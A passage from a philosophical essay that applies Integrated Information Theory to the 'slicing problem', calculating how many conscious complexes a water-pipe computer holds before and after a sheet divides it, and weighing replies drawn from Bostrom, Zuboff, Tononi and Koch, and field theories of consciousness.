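They also claim that each half has the same Φ as the original machine. This is correct for the copying loop with whole pipes as units. The original and the two halves each have two distinctions, two relations and a Φ of 4 ibits. The four half-pipes together do not have a Φ of 8 ibits, because they are not a complex and only a complex has a Φ-structure.

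The claim depends on the grain, as the mixing machine shows. When the machine is dry and uncut, its four half-pipes form a single complex. Several partitions tie as the least disruptive relative to their maximum possible effect, each having half that effect. The front–back partition is one of them, and the tie rule gives a φ_s of 4 ibits. When the machine is wet, every set has a φ_s of 0 because no half-pipe makes any difference: the other half of the same stretch would keep the next stretch wet without it.

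| The uncut machine | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pipes are units | One complex, 2 ibits | Two complexes, 2 ibits each |
| Half-pipes are units and mix; all dry | One complex, 4 ibits | Two complexes, 2 ibits each |
| Half-pipes are units and mix; all wet | No complex | Two complexes, 2 ibits each |
| Half-pipes are units and never mix | Two complexes, 2 ibits each | Two complexes, 2 ibits each |

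Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe the case in the first row, where the cut turns one conscious system into two exact copies of it. In the second row, the cut also turns one system into two, but neither is a copy of the original. In the uncut machine, the dryness of A₁ implies that both B₁ and B₂ were dry, and no unit in a two-unit loop can have a cause like that. In the third row, the cut creates two complexes where there were none, and in the last row it creates no complexes.

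Each half has the same Φ as the uncut machine only if its complex and the uncut machine's complex have the same number of units, in corresponding states, with the same probabilities in their transition probability matrices. Running the same program as the uncut machine, or looking like it, is not enough.

Real pipes might not meet the condition on probabilities. A thinner stream is easier to disturb, and a gate calibrated for the full stream might respond incorrectly to half of it. Suppose the uncut pipes copy correctly 95% of the time and the half-pipes 90% of the time. By the IIT 4.0 formula, each half has a lower φ_s than the original, 1.37 ibits instead of 1.67. By the revised formula, each half has a higher φ_s, 0.304 instead of 0.148, because less reliable pipes leave more alternatives open. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, discussing theories that attach consciousness to physical fields,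 list a higher error rate as one way the halves might be lesser than the original, but under the revised version of IIT it can have the opposite effect.

### Whether two identical structures are one experience

So far we have counted complexes. To count experiences, we also need to know whether two complexes can share one. IIT identifies an experience with the Φ-structure of a complex, and the front and back loops have Φ-structures that are alike in every respect. In IIT's terms, the type reading would be that the two loops have the same experience, so the sliced machine contains only one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider the token reading more natural for IIT, but they note that a type theorist could appeal to the shared causal structure of the halves.

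The argument depends on what "same" means. Two new coins have the same design, but they are still two coins. *The Fundamental Identity*, an entry in the IIT Wiki, explains that similarities between experiences should correspond to similarities between their Φ-structures. This implies that the front and the back feel exactly alike, but not that there is only one experience.

The two Φ-structures are also separate in IIT's mathematics, because every distinction is tied to particular units. The distinctions at the front concern A₁ and B₁, and those at the back concern A₂ and B₂. The two structures therefore share no distinctions, although we can match their distinctions one to one.

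A type theorist may reply that the names of the units don't matter, because what an experience is like depends on how its distinctions relate to each other. If we erase the names, a single pattern remains. But for IIT, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, and the pattern has none beyond that of the two loops. Destroying the front loop removes the causes and effects at the front and leaves those at the back unchanged. It's hard to see how the pattern could be the thing that exists and the loops merely its copies, unless IIT gives up its criterion of existence.

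Tononi and Boly (2025) take a similar view in *Integrated Information Theory: A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, which describes a universe that condenses into non-overlapping entities, each a complex with its own cause-effect structure. They write that the contents of experience exist "within each individual mind, rather than in a Platonic heaven". That remark is about contents such as apples, beauty and justice, and does not address duplicate minds. Still, a single experience that belonged equally to every matching loop in the universe would closely resemble the Platonic contents they reject, because it would not be confined to an individual mind.

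The axioms leave open whether the sliced machine has one experience or two. Every experience exists for itself, but the type theorist can agree and add that this one exists for itself in two places. Every experience is also "this one", but Tononi and Boly explain the phrase by contrast with other possible experiences, such as seeing a different room, and the experience at the back is not a different possibility from the one at the front. They support the integration axiom by pointing out that nobody can conceive of an experience whose left side belongs to one person and whose right side belongs to another. In the sliced machine, however, each loop has the whole experience. It isn't surprising that the axioms don't settle the number, since they come from introspection and everything would seem the same from within whether there was one experience or two.

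IIT as published gives the token reading, because its exclusion postulate requires the substrate of an experience to be one definite set of units, "neither less nor more". On the type reading, a single experience would have two such sets, each sufficient without the other. The two sets can't be combined into one substrate, because the four half-pipes together have a φ_s of 0. A supporter of IIT could change the postulate to allow several substrates for one experience. This would not contradict anything introspection reveals, since the postulates don't follow logically from the axioms, but it would be a different theory.

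A type reading based on Φ-structures would also differ from the one Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe, which counts kinds of computation. Suppose the front loop is wet and the back loop is dry. They are in different states and no longer run the same computation, but each still has two distinctions and two relations, with the same values and arrangement. If only the structure matters, and not the labels "wet" and "dry", this is still one type of experience. The binary counter and the ring counter show the opposite mismatch, since they do the same job with different causal structures. In larger networks, a change of state usually changes the Φ-structure too, so halves whose states diverged would normally become two types. When that happened would depend on their causes and effects, and might not be when their computations first differed.

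### Bostrom's duplication and Zuboff's one self

Bostrom's arguments for Duplication, the thesis that two identical brains have two experiences, don't assume IIT, so they provide an independent check on this result. Bostrom distinguishes the number of experiences from the number of persons. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two persons might share one. Duplication, like the slicing problem, concerns only the number of experiences.

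Bostrom argues partly from ethics. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain to the world, so the pain would be no reason not to make it. If the universe is also infinite, every possible state of a human brain almost certainly occurs somewhere, so every possible pain already exists and nothing we do could cause another. Bostrom thinks we should reject a view that makes it impossible to hurt anyone.

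Bruno, a contributor to a mailing list, called this "wishful thinking" in a 2008 reply, and suggested that ethics could depend on how rare or common an experience is relative to others. Bostrom can partly defend himself, since he holds that the difference between Duplication and Unification lies partly in their implications for ethics and evidence. If so, it is fair to use those implications to choose between them. But the number of experiences and their value are less closely linked than his argument requires. A participant in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, an online discussion, asks whether two identical streams of experience might exist without being twice as valuable as one. Anyone who thinks so can accept Duplication and still have little objection to making the copy. Our moral reactions to copying are therefore weak evidence about how many experiences there are.

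His argument about distant brains fits IIT better. His complaint that a match in another galaxy could stop your brain from producing experience is not quite fair, since a defender of Unification can say that both brains produce the same single experience. But whether your brain's activity adds an experience to the universe would still depend on the other galaxy. This dependence doesn't fit IIT, because a loop that has no influence on a complex cannot affect its φ_s. The back loop's distance therefore makes no difference. The basis for this is IIT's intrinsicality postulate, which gives the theory's supporters a principled ground for Duplication that doesn't depend on ethics.

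Zuboff would reject the starting point. He compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are one novel with one Huck, and cutting both copies down the spine and exchanging their first halves changes the copies but not the novel. He suggests that people who had only ever seen one copy of each book might never notice the difference between a novel and a copy, and that we are in the same position with experiences. For him, the feeling that an experience is "this" one, "here" and "mine" is part of the pattern and occurs equally in every copy.

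The comparison with a novel and its copies explains how Unification could be true even though each half of the machine would seem to itself to be the only one. It doesn't show that experiences are more like novels than like copies. Under IIT they are more like copies, because a copy can affect other things and be affected by them, whereas a novel considered apart from all its copies can't.

Zuboff also has a statistical argument. If you find a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, you should suspect that they have heads on both sides, because fair coins would all land heads only once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ throws. He thinks your existence is similar. It was wildly improbable if it required one particular collection of matter to come together in the right way, but not if any suitable matter would have done. He concludes that your existence is strong evidence that the particular matter is irrelevant.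 Even if this reasoning is sound, its conclusion is about who you are, namely that you would have existed whichever half of the machine somebody had built. It doesn't settle whether you would be the subject of one experience or two with both halves running.

Zuboff goes beyond the type reading. He imagines that one of two duplicate brains registers a jab in the back while the other hears a familiar voice. The experiences now differ in type, yet he holds that a single subject has both, just as he believes a patient does after surgeons cut the connection between the brain's hemispheres. In his view, an experience is yours solely because of its immediacy, which every experience has. He concludes that there is only one self in all conscious life, and that an experience can be yours without particular matter, a particular pattern or the integration of contents. IIT takes integration to be essential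 to every experience and uses it to find where one conscious system ends and another begins. Its supporters could borrow the comparison with novels, but they could not accept Zuboff's conclusion without giving up the boundaries that φ_s is supposed to determine.

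## Counting when the two halves are partly connected

A sheet can leak or stop partway through the machine. Water at the front then still has some effect on water at the back, so we cannot search for complexes on each side independently. The count has to change somewhere between an open pipe and a perfect seal, and IIT's formulas are precise enough to locate the change, at least in a very small machine.

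### A leaky sheet between two loops

The two copying loops are again A₁ and B₁ at the front and A₂ and B₂ at the back, with all four half-pipes wet, but this time the sheet has holes. At each step, each half-pipe independently copies either its partner on its own side, with probability 1 − q, or the corresponding half-pipe on the other side, with probability q. The cut is complete when q is 0. When q is 1/2, a half-pipe is equally likely to copy either side, as if there were no sheet. Sliding the sheet in means lowering q from 1/2 to 0.

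Random copying is a crude model of water, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The numbers come from applying the published formulas to an invented machine. Unless otherwise noted, the formula for φ_s is the IIT 4.0 version without the 2025 revision.

The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds everything outside a candidate fixed in its current state, so when the candidate is the front loop alone, the back half-pipes stay wet. If B₁ is wet, A₁ is certain to be wet next. If B₁ were dry, A₁ would still be wet with probability q, because it might copy the back. Replacing B₁'s signal with noise therefore lowers the probability that A₁ stays wet from 1 to (1 + q)/2. Replacing A₁'s signal has the same effect on B₁, so the total loss from severing both connections is 2 log₂(2/(1 + q)).

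The cause side is weaker. The loop's four possible earlier states would have led to the present one with probabilities 1, q, q and q², which add up to (1 + q)². The probability that both half-pipes were wet before is therefore only 1/(1 + q)², and multiplying the loss by this gives

φ_s(one loop) = 2 log₂(2/(1 + q)) / (1 + q)²

For all four half-pipes, the minimum partition separates the front from the back. Each half-pipe then copies a random signal with probability q, so it stays wet with probability 1 − q/2, and the loss across the four is −4 log₂(1 − q/2). On the cause side, A₁ and A₂ are certain to be wet now if B₁ and B₂ were both wet. If only one of them was wet, the probability is q(1 − q), and if neither was, it is 0. These add up to 1 + 2q(1 − q), and the same sum applies to the other stretch of pipe, so

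φ_s(all four) = −4 log₂(1 − q/2) / (1 + 2q(1 − q))²

The journal version of IIT 4.0 averages the background, which changes the value for a loop but not for any of the four half-pipes, because they have no background.

| q | One loop, preprint | One loop, journal version | All four | Complexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | Two |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.21 | Two |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 0.35 | Two |
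| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 | Two |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 | One (preprint) or two (journal) |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.74 | One |

The four half-pipes overtake the loops at q ≈ 0.380 under the preprint's rule and at q ≈ 0.405 under the journal's.

None of the other candidate sets has the highest φ_s at any q between 0 and 1/2. A single half-pipe has no effect on itself, and A₁ and A₂ have no effect on each other, so these sets have a φ_s of 0. Diagonal pairs such as A₁ and B₂ have a positive φ_s, as does any set of three. But at the preprint's crossover, where the loops and the whole both have 0.56 ibits, a diagonal pair has only 0.23 and a set of three has 0.25.

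No other partition of the whole machine does less damage than separating front from back. At the crossover, that separation loses 0.15 ibits per possible connection on the effect side. Detaching a single half-pipe loses at least 0.28, and separating the two As from the two Bs loses 0.5.

### What happens at the crossover

The count changes abruptly even though the quantities in the formulas change smoothly. As q rises from 0.37 to 0.39, a loop's φ_s falls from 0.58 to 0.54 and the whole's rises from 0.55 to 0.57. These small changes reverse their order, which determines which sets are complexes under the exclusion rule. The machine's actual behavior is the same on both sides of the crossover, because once all four half-pipes are wet, they stay wet whatever q is. The only difference is in what would happen if some of them were dry.

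The table also shows that the cut changes even φ_s at this grain, although Gómez-Emilsson and Percy claim that each half has the same Φ as the uncut machine. Before the sheet goes in, there is one complex with 0.74 ibits, and afterwards two with 2 ibits each. Mixing makes the past ambiguous, because a wet half-pipe could have copied either side, and the sheet removes that ambiguity. In the machine from the complete cut, where either half of a stretch could wet both halves of the next, the sheet lowered φ_s from 4 ibits to 2. So whether slicing raises or lowers φ_s depends on how the water mixes.

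Mayner and colleagues' 2025 revision of φ_s changes the results much more than the choice of background rule does. Under the revision, all-wet pipes that never make a mistake have a φ_s of 0 at every q. If each half-pipe instead miscopies the state of the side it picked one time in a hundred, a loop's differentiation limits its φ_s to 0.029 ibits. The whole has four half-pipes, twice as many as a loop, so it has twice the differentiation and a limit of 0.058 ibits. The whole becomes the complex once the loss across the sheet exceeds 0.029 ibits, at q ≈ 0.011.

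| Chance of a copying error | Crossover, IIT 4.0 preprint | Crossover, 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.265 |

Under the revision, slicing a very reliable machine requires a nearly perfect sheet. A leak that affects about one copying step in ninety is enough to keep the two loops together as one conscious system. The revision also reverses the effect of a complete cut on φ_s. With an error rate of 0.01, slicing lowers the value from 0.058 ibits for the uncut machine to 0.029 for each half.

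### Halves in different states

So far the front and back have been in the same state. Now suppose that the front loop is wet, the back loop is dry and q is 0.4. A front half-pipe stays wet with probability 0.6, because it might copy the dry side. Replacing the signals from the back with noise raises this probability to 0.8, since a random signal is wet half the time. The partition therefore doesn't lower the probability of the state the system specifies, so the four half-pipes together have a φ_s of 0. Each loop has 0.72 ibits, so there are two complexes.

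By the preprint's rule, the same pipes with the same leak contain one complex when they are all wet and two when the front is wet and the back is dry. The number can change without anyone touching the sheet. From the mixed state, there is about a 12% chance that the next step leaves all four half-pipes wet or all four dry. If that happens, the two complexes become one, and they stay one because neither of those states ever changes by itself.

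*Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, 2025) points out that changing which neurons in a brain are firing could move the boundaries of the main complex, the one with the highest φ_s, even if every neuron and connection stayed the same. So when the cut is partial, the hardware alone doesn't determine how many conscious systems there are, whereas after a complete cut no state can join the halves.

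### Bostrom's fractional experiences

Bostrom's copper computer also has an intermediate stage between one mind and two, but he reaches a different conclusion about it. He considers two ways of inserting the insulation gradually.

In one of Bostrom's cases, the builder fully insulates a few components and then extends the insulation to more of them. Bostrom argues that duplicating every gate separately changes little, because the outputs of each pair of gates merge before they reach the next pair. If a wire in the upper half fails, the circuit still performs the same computation. A single gate is also far too simple to have an experience. But as the insulated stretches grow longer, one of them will eventually contain enough circuitry, for long enough, to support part of a separate stream of experience. Bostrom thinks this kind of partial duplication needs no new criterion. In his view, a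 duplicated segment adds experience if it would have generated experience on its own.

IIT matches Bostrom's view of the early stages but uses a different test. Suppose a perfect sheet covers the connections from the As to the Bs, while water still mixes evenly on its way from the Bs to the As. With all the half-pipes wet, the four together have a φ_s of 0.55 ibits and each loop has 0.28, so there is still one complex. Yet either loop would be conscious under IIT 4.0 if it stood alone. So under IIT, a segment that passes Bostrom's test still has no experience of its own while it is part of a larger system with a higher φ_s.

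Bostrom's other method is to put a very thin insulator through the entire machine at once and thicken it gradually. He models the imperfect insulator as an unreliable switch between the two halves of every wire, gate and memory register. At any moment, each switch lets a signal pass with probability P. The machine's halves are as connected as they were before the insulation when P is 1, and are two separate computers when P is 0.

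If the switches all operated in the same way, and only once at the start of a run, they would either connect the halves or separate them, and whether there was one mind or two would depend on chance. Counting is harder when the switches operate repeatedly, so that the halves are never connected or separated for long. As P falls smoothly from 1 to 0, the number of experiences must either jump from one to two at some value of P or pass through the numbers in between. Bostrom argues that in some cases involving unreliable components, the number is a fraction.

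With the unreliable switches, Bostrom uses the fraction to count experiences that are the same in quality, and he thinks there can be more than one of them but fewer than two. This is different from an experience with pieces missing, which his first method can produce when an insulated stretch supports only part of the original stream.

IIT doesn't allow a fractional number of experiences. The count is the number of sets of units that have a higher φ_s than every set that overlaps with them. Even an exact tie doesn't produce a fraction. At q ≈ 0.380, the two loops tie with the whole machine, and the theory's rule for overlapping ties excludes them all, leaving only sets with lower φ_s as candidate complexes.

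In IIT, each system's φ_s and Φ vary continuously, but neither measures a share of a second experience, so they cannot stand in for Bostrom's fraction. The leak can also change the pattern of causes and effects, and with it what the experience is like. For both reasons, under IIT the number of experiences could not rise from 1 to 1.5 to 2 while their quality stayed fixed.

Some philosophers find whole-number counts of subjects stranger than the alternative. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue that cases can be indeterminate or intermediate between one subject and a larger whole number, or between none and one. They draw partly on Daniel Dennett's "multiple drafts" theory, on which different versions of an experience exist at different times, and list Bostrom's view among those similar to their own. IIT's axioms do not rule out such cases, because they concern what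 an experience includes, not how many experiences there are. IIT gets its definite number from the exclusion postulate.

It would be hard to drop the exclusion postulate to allow intermediate cases. In the leaky machine at q = 0.3, nine different sets of half-pipes have a positive φ_s: the two loops, the two diagonal pairs, the four sets of three, and the whole. If each had an experience, four half-pipes would support nine experiences. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson point out another problem. On their reading of IIT, a complex is one experiencing entity because its parts no longer exist as entities in their own right, and the theory uses this to explain why many pieces of information appear together in one experience. Without exclusion, the theory loses that explanation.

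### Dividing a brain and joining two

The closest human equivalent to a leaky sheet is the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch imagine progressively weakening these fibres. They predict that at some moment a minimal change in communication between the hemispheres would split a single experience into two, one of them belonging to the language-dominant hemisphere. This would happen when the integrated information of the whole brain fell below that of each hemisphere. They used an earlier version of IIT, which compared candidates by Φ instead of φ_s, but the prediction has the same form as the crossover in the table.

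IIT 4.0 permits a slightly earlier split when the halves are unequal. Suppose the left hemisphere has a higher φ_s than the whole brain, while the right has a lower one. The left is then a complex, which excludes the whole. The search continues among the remaining units, and the right hemisphere can become a separate complex despite its lower φ_s. In the water computer, this could happen if the sheet were off-centre and the thinner half less reliable. With a sheet down the middle, the two halves reach the crossover together.

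Tononi and Koch take it as known that patients have two minds after surgery to separate the hemispheres. If they are right, these cases are evidence that a deep enough cut divides one experience into two, which is a problem for any theory that ties consciousness only to the amount of living tissue. But the evidence covers only brains before and after the cut. It doesn't show whether a partly connected brain would have one mind, two, or Bostrom's one and a half, so it cannot confirm that the split is all-or-none.

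IIT applies the same process in reverse to joined brains. Two people who talk to each other form a system with a positive Φ, since each affects the other. But Tononi and Koch expect this value to be much lower than the Φ of the complex in either brain, so on their account there are two experiences and no third one for the pair. Their example is a network of five small interacting complexes, each with a Φ of 0.19, which together form a larger system with a Φ of only 0.03. They deny for the same reason that the United States is conscious, however much its citizens communicate.

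A direct connection between two brains could carry much more information than conversation does. If someone added fibres between the brains one at a time, the exclusion rule implies that the two experiences would become one when the joint system's φ_s exceeded that of each brain, and neither brain would then have an experience of its own. Until that point, each person could receive a great deal of information from the other without sharing an experience.

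Tononi and Koch wrote this eleven years before the revision. In the revised theory, the comparison depends on how noisy the parts are. Two nearly error-free machines could each have such low differentiation that a small amount of signaling would join them, as it does the loops that err one time in a hundred. Noisier parts could communicate more and remain separate. Under the revised theory, then, observing that two systems interact less with each other than within themselves isn't enough to show that they are separate.

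### Whether a mind can appear at a threshold

Many people will find it hard to believe that a tiny change in a leak could add a mind to the world. The philosopher David Chalmers raised a related worry about replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips, a case that Shanahan adapts. If the fully silicon brain had no experience, experience must either fade during the replacement or vanish suddenly. Chalmers finds sudden disappearance implausible because replacing one neuron would then eliminate an entire field of experience, and he knows of no comparable break in the laws of nature. He finds gradual fading implausible too, and concludes that the silicon brain would be conscious. Critics of the argument include Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*.

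The leaky sheet isolates the worry better than Chalmers's case, in which something physical replaces a neuron. Nothing in the water machine has to be replaced, and all-wet pipes behave identically at q = 0.37 and q = 0.39. At the crossover, any distinctions and relations that reach across the sheet drop out of the Φ-structure at once, although the influence they depend on has hardly weakened. Someone who identifies experience with causal structure might have expected a small change in causes and effects to produce a small change in experience.

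IIT's developers accept the consequence. Tononi and Koch give the sudden division of a brain as an example of the theory's counterintuitive predictions. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson note that the journal version of IIT 4.0 also accepts that consciousness is sensitive to tiny changes, an implication that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticised in 2018.

The complaint about laws of nature has a good reply. IIT's law is the same at every value of q, and φ_s varies continuously for each candidate. The count can still change suddenly because IIT selects the candidate with the largest φ_s, and a different candidate can become the largest while all the values change smoothly. In the same way, if one mountain slowly rises past its sinking neighbour, the highest peak changes at a single moment.

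The comparison with mountains is limited because having an experience is supposed to be a fact about the system itself, not about how it compares with others. A mountain doesn't change when it stops being the highest, but when the whole machine overtakes the loops, each loop goes from having an experience to having none, even though its own φ_s has barely changed. Defenders of IIT can reply that the loop was never independent of its surroundings, since water was leaking in from the other side. But they still need the exclusion postulate to claim that a comparison between overlapping candidates decides which of them exists for itself.

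Chalmers's objection is weaker against a change from one conscious system to two than against a change from one to none. Anyone who insists on counting in whole numbers has to accept a jump somewhere, and this includes functionalists who count one mind before slicing and two afterwards. To avoid the jump, they would have to accept fractional counts, indeterminacy, or the type reading. IIT at least derives the location of the jump from a general rule, whereas Gómez-Emilsson and Percy found that other theories rely on a threshold they don't specify.

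A more serious problem is that the location changes so much between versions of the theory. With an error rate of 0.01 and a leak of q = 0.1, there are two minds under the IIT 4.0 formula and one under the 2025 revision. If the number of minds is a fact about the machine, at most one formula can be right, and we can't tell which from the machine's behaviour.

### Following a self from one moment to the next

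Counting complexes at each moment does not settle whether experiences at successive moments belong to the same self. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson examine this question for a main complex that moves around a network. They sort the moves by distance, the number of connections between the old complex and the new one. If the two share a unit, the distance is 0, and it is easy to think of one self whose boundaries have shifted. If they are neighbours, the distance is 1, and Percy and Gómez-Emilsson compare the move to a fire that spreads to a new place while burning out in the old.

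At a distance of 2 or more, the main complex disappears from one region and a larger one appears in another, with other units in between. The paper presents this as a dilemma. The original self may stay where it was while a new, larger one arises elsewhere, in which case the self that speaks for a person is not always the most integrated one in the brain. Or the self may move to the new complex without crossing the space between them, which would need a physical explanation.

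They describe five responses to the dilemma. A theorist can accept either side, or deny that selves last from one moment to the next, which leaves nothing to stay or move. A theorist can also redefine a complex, for instance as a pattern in the underlying units, but then the units do all the causal work, and it is hard to see what the conscious self contributes. The last response is to deny that experience ever combines many pieces of information, which would make binding separate units unnecessary.

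In the published reviews of *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, a reviewer who disclosed being a developer of IIT called the criticism constructive and recommended publication with minor revisions, but objected to an assumption behind the dilemma. IIT doesn't require a person's experience to correspond to the complex with the highest φ_s in the brain. The corresponding complex only needs a higher φ_s than the sets that overlap with it, and a Φ-structure that accounts for the properties of the experience. The submitted manuscript said that if the largest complex might belong to someone else, researchers would no longer know what to look for. The reviewer answered that they should look for the complex whose structure matches the experience. The published paper accepts that this remains possible in principle, though searching smaller complexes would take more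 work.

The other reviewer doubted that the self's move is non-local, because signals in a brain travel through the intervening tissue and a model with coarse time steps leaves out this travel. This seems right about the signals, but it doesn't explain what makes the complex at the end the same self as the one at the beginning. The same reviewer thought that the only feasible response for a supporter of IIT was to give up a permanent self.

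Slicing produces a fork, which Percy and Gómez-Emilsson mention only in passing. They ask which successor the original self would follow and leave the answer to IIT's developers. If the uncut machine is one complex of four half-pipes, each loop shares two units with it after the cut. Both successors are at a distance of 0, so closeness gives no reason to say that the self went to the front or the back. IIT can still count one experience before the cut and two after it, whether or not either later experience belongs to the earlier self.

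Counting experiences is harder while the system is changing. IIT 4.0 treats a complex as existing across its whole extent for a complete time step, but physical changes take time to spread. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson calculate that light needs about 0.33 nanoseconds to cross 10 centimetres, which is probably far shorter than the time step of a human experience but much longer than the theory's smallest time steps. They ask whether millions of tiny experiences might occur in that interval, and they expect that IIT's developers can find a mathematical solution. The same problem arises with the sheet, which might take a second to slide into place. If the time step with the highest φ_s is longer than a second, the TPM changes partway through a step. The published rules start from a fixed TPM, so they do not assign the machine a number of experiences until the sheet has stopped.

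## Whether doubling the count is an objection to the theory

Under IIT, a suitable machine contains one complex before the sheet goes in and two afterwards. Many people will feel that a theory with this result must be wrong, because the sheet adds nothing that could account for a second mind. We need to turn that feeling into an argument to judge whether it counts against IIT.

### An argument from conservation

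Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe the intuition as a conservation principle, on which the total volume of experience is connected to the volume of the physical material that supports it. An argument against IIT could use the principle like this:

1. The total amount of experience depends on the amount of matter or energy that supports it.
2. Inserting the sheet leaves the amount of matter and energy unchanged.
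3. Under IIT, inserting the sheet doubles the amount of experience.
4. Therefore, IIT is false.

This goes further than Gómez-Emilsson and Percy do. They warn against relying on any single intuition, since it once seemed obvious that the sun went around the earth and that living things contained a vital force. They also say the relation between matter and experience may be far from linear. A nonlinear relation would not answer the argument against IIT, though. If total experience is any function of the amount of matter, the same amount of matter must always give the same total, and slicing violates that.

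Ordinary brains also violate the first premise. A brain contains the same matter in dreamless sleep as it does when the person is awake. Energy use tracks consciousness slightly better, because the brain uses less energy under a general anaesthetic, but during a convulsive seizure it uses more than usual while the person is unconscious. The premise is therefore false as it stands, whether or not anyone could build a water computer.

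Its appeal probably comes from cases in which matter and experience increase together. Two people have twice as much brain tissue as one. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a teletransporter that leaves the original traveller in place and produces a copy elsewhere. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy see no intuitive problem with a second consciousness in this case, because the copy has its own matter. But that matter is also organised as a brain. Such cases double both the matter and the organisation, so we can't use them to tell whether experience depends on one or the other. Slicing doubles the number of organised systems while the amount of matter stays the same.

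IIT ties the amount of experience to organisation, so systems with the same number of units can have very different amounts of experience even without slicing. Six units with varied connections can have about 1,500 times the Φ of six units that copy each other in a ring. Anyone who thinks experience should depend on the amount of matter therefore already has a reason to reject IIT. Slicing the copying loop has a much smaller effect, raising its total Φ only from 4 to 8.

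The second premise is true, but the sheet does change whether the front and the back can affect each other. In a replica of a human brain, moving the sheet once would end billions of these interactions. A bundle of bare copper strands can carry only one telegraph signal at a time, but if you insulate the strands from each other, each can carry its own. Nobody thinks this breaks a law of nature, although the amount of copper is the same.

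A weaker and more plausible principle is that a given amount of matter can support only a limited amount of experience. IIT is compatible with a limit of this kind. Complexes never share units, so a machine with n of the smallest units can contain at most n complexes. Under IIT, slicing does increase the number of conscious systems, but not indefinitely. If the machine's pipes are a million units deep, nobody can halve every slice more than 19 times, because a twentieth round would need 1,048,576 slices.

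### What each reply costs

A defender of IIT can accept the doubling or try to explain it away.

| Reply | Minds before the sheet | Minds after the sheet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the doubling | One | Two | Experience is easy to multiply |
| Deny that the uncut machine was one system | Two or more | The same number | Ordinary pipes could contain crowds of minds |
| Deny that the machine has a high Φ | None, or only trivial ones | None, or only trivial ones | This fails for a replica |
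| Add a physical quantity to the theory | One | Two lesser ones | IIT's postulates give no reason for it |

IIT's developers can accept the doubling without changing the theory. It follows from rules they adopted for other reasons, such as explaining why two people in conversation don't form a third mind. They have also accepted stranger consequences, including that a grid of XOR gates would be conscious. The doubling mostly raises an ethical problem for them, since all the minds that repeated slicing produces might matter morally.

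A more comfortable reply is that the uncut machine was already several systems, so the sheet created no new system. This is the right answer for a machine whose layers of water never affect each other, but it means that a single pipe could belong to many minds. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy, 2024) lists avoiding this result among the main attractions of computational theories, and a defender who gives this reply gives up that attraction. The reply also depends on the layers staying separate, because IIT's count can still go from one to two if water mixes between them.

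Whoever gives this reply must also derive the earlier count from IIT's rules rather than choose it for convenience. Percy argues that the boundary of a computing system is usually up to the observer. He imagines a laptop that displays a maths problem to a robot, which works out the answer and speaks it to a blind user. For the user, the relevant algorithm runs on the laptop and the robot together, but somebody else could draw the boundary around the laptop alone. IIT handles this better than most theories, because if the robot never affects the laptop, the pair has a φ_s of 0, whatever the user finds useful. Still, Percy includes IIT among the theories for which questions remain, and its rule gives a definite boundary only if real matter has a best grain.

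A defender of the theory can answer the objection by denying that the machine has a high Φ if the machine merely simulates a brain, but not if it is a replica. The objection needs only a machine that is possible in principle, so it doesn't matter whether anyone will ever build a brain out of water pipes. The same objection can be made with the XOR grid. If Tononi is right about what the grid experiences, slicing it would multiply experiences of something like empty space, though this is less disturbing than multiplying human lives.

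The last reply changes the theory. Suppose the amount of experience is Φ × m, where m is the mass of water in the complex. The uncut machine has Φ × m, and the sliced machine has

2 × Φ × (m ÷ 2) = Φ × m

so slicing creates no extra experience. It may seem meaningless to say that each half has a smaller amount of an experience that feels exactly the same, but Bostrom gives the idea a sense. If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 without feeling any different, he says, there is less pain in the same way that there is less pain when one subject has it instead of two.

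The idea may be coherent, but it has odd consequences. Draining half the water from an uncut machine would halve the experience, even if every gate still worked. A person with heavy neurons would have more experience than a person with light ones connected in the same way. IIT's postulates also concern only cause-effect power, so they give no basis for including m. A defender would need a new postulate, and it is hard to see which feature of experience would support it.

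### Whether a field theory escapes

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would rather start from a physical quantity than add one later. They think the most promising candidates are theories that identify consciousness with a region of a physical field, usually the electromagnetic field that the brain's electrical activity produces. Hunt and Jones summarise one version in *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, an editorial introducing a collection on the subject. They hold that neurons and synapses are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and that the field may be its primary seat.

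A field theorist could dismiss the slicing problem by pointing out that the water computer uses the wrong physics. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this kind of answer uninteresting. They want a theory on which nobody could slice the conscious system itself, whatever it is made of, into two separate systems that each have the original experience. They set three requirements:

- The theory must have a physically grounded way to determine how conscious a system is, such as the energy or charge in a field.
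- It must explain, again in physical terms, why experience is unified and has limits.
- It should explain why evolution made use of consciousness. This would increase confidence in the theory but isn't strictly necessary, because consciousness might have no effects.

IIT's supporters could claim to meet the first two, with Φ as the measure and the exclusion postulate as the source of the limits. But Φ, unlike energy, isn't a quantity that two halves have to share. If a slice divides a field, each part has less energy than the whole, and the total doesn't grow.

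However, slicing the machine doesn't simply split the energy in two, because a field's energy is proportional to the square of its strength. Suppose each half produces the original field at half the strength, and the halves are then moved far apart. Each has a quarter of the original energy, so together they have half. If the amount of experience depended on this energy, the total would fall when the halves separated and rise when they came back together, with no change in the amount of matter.

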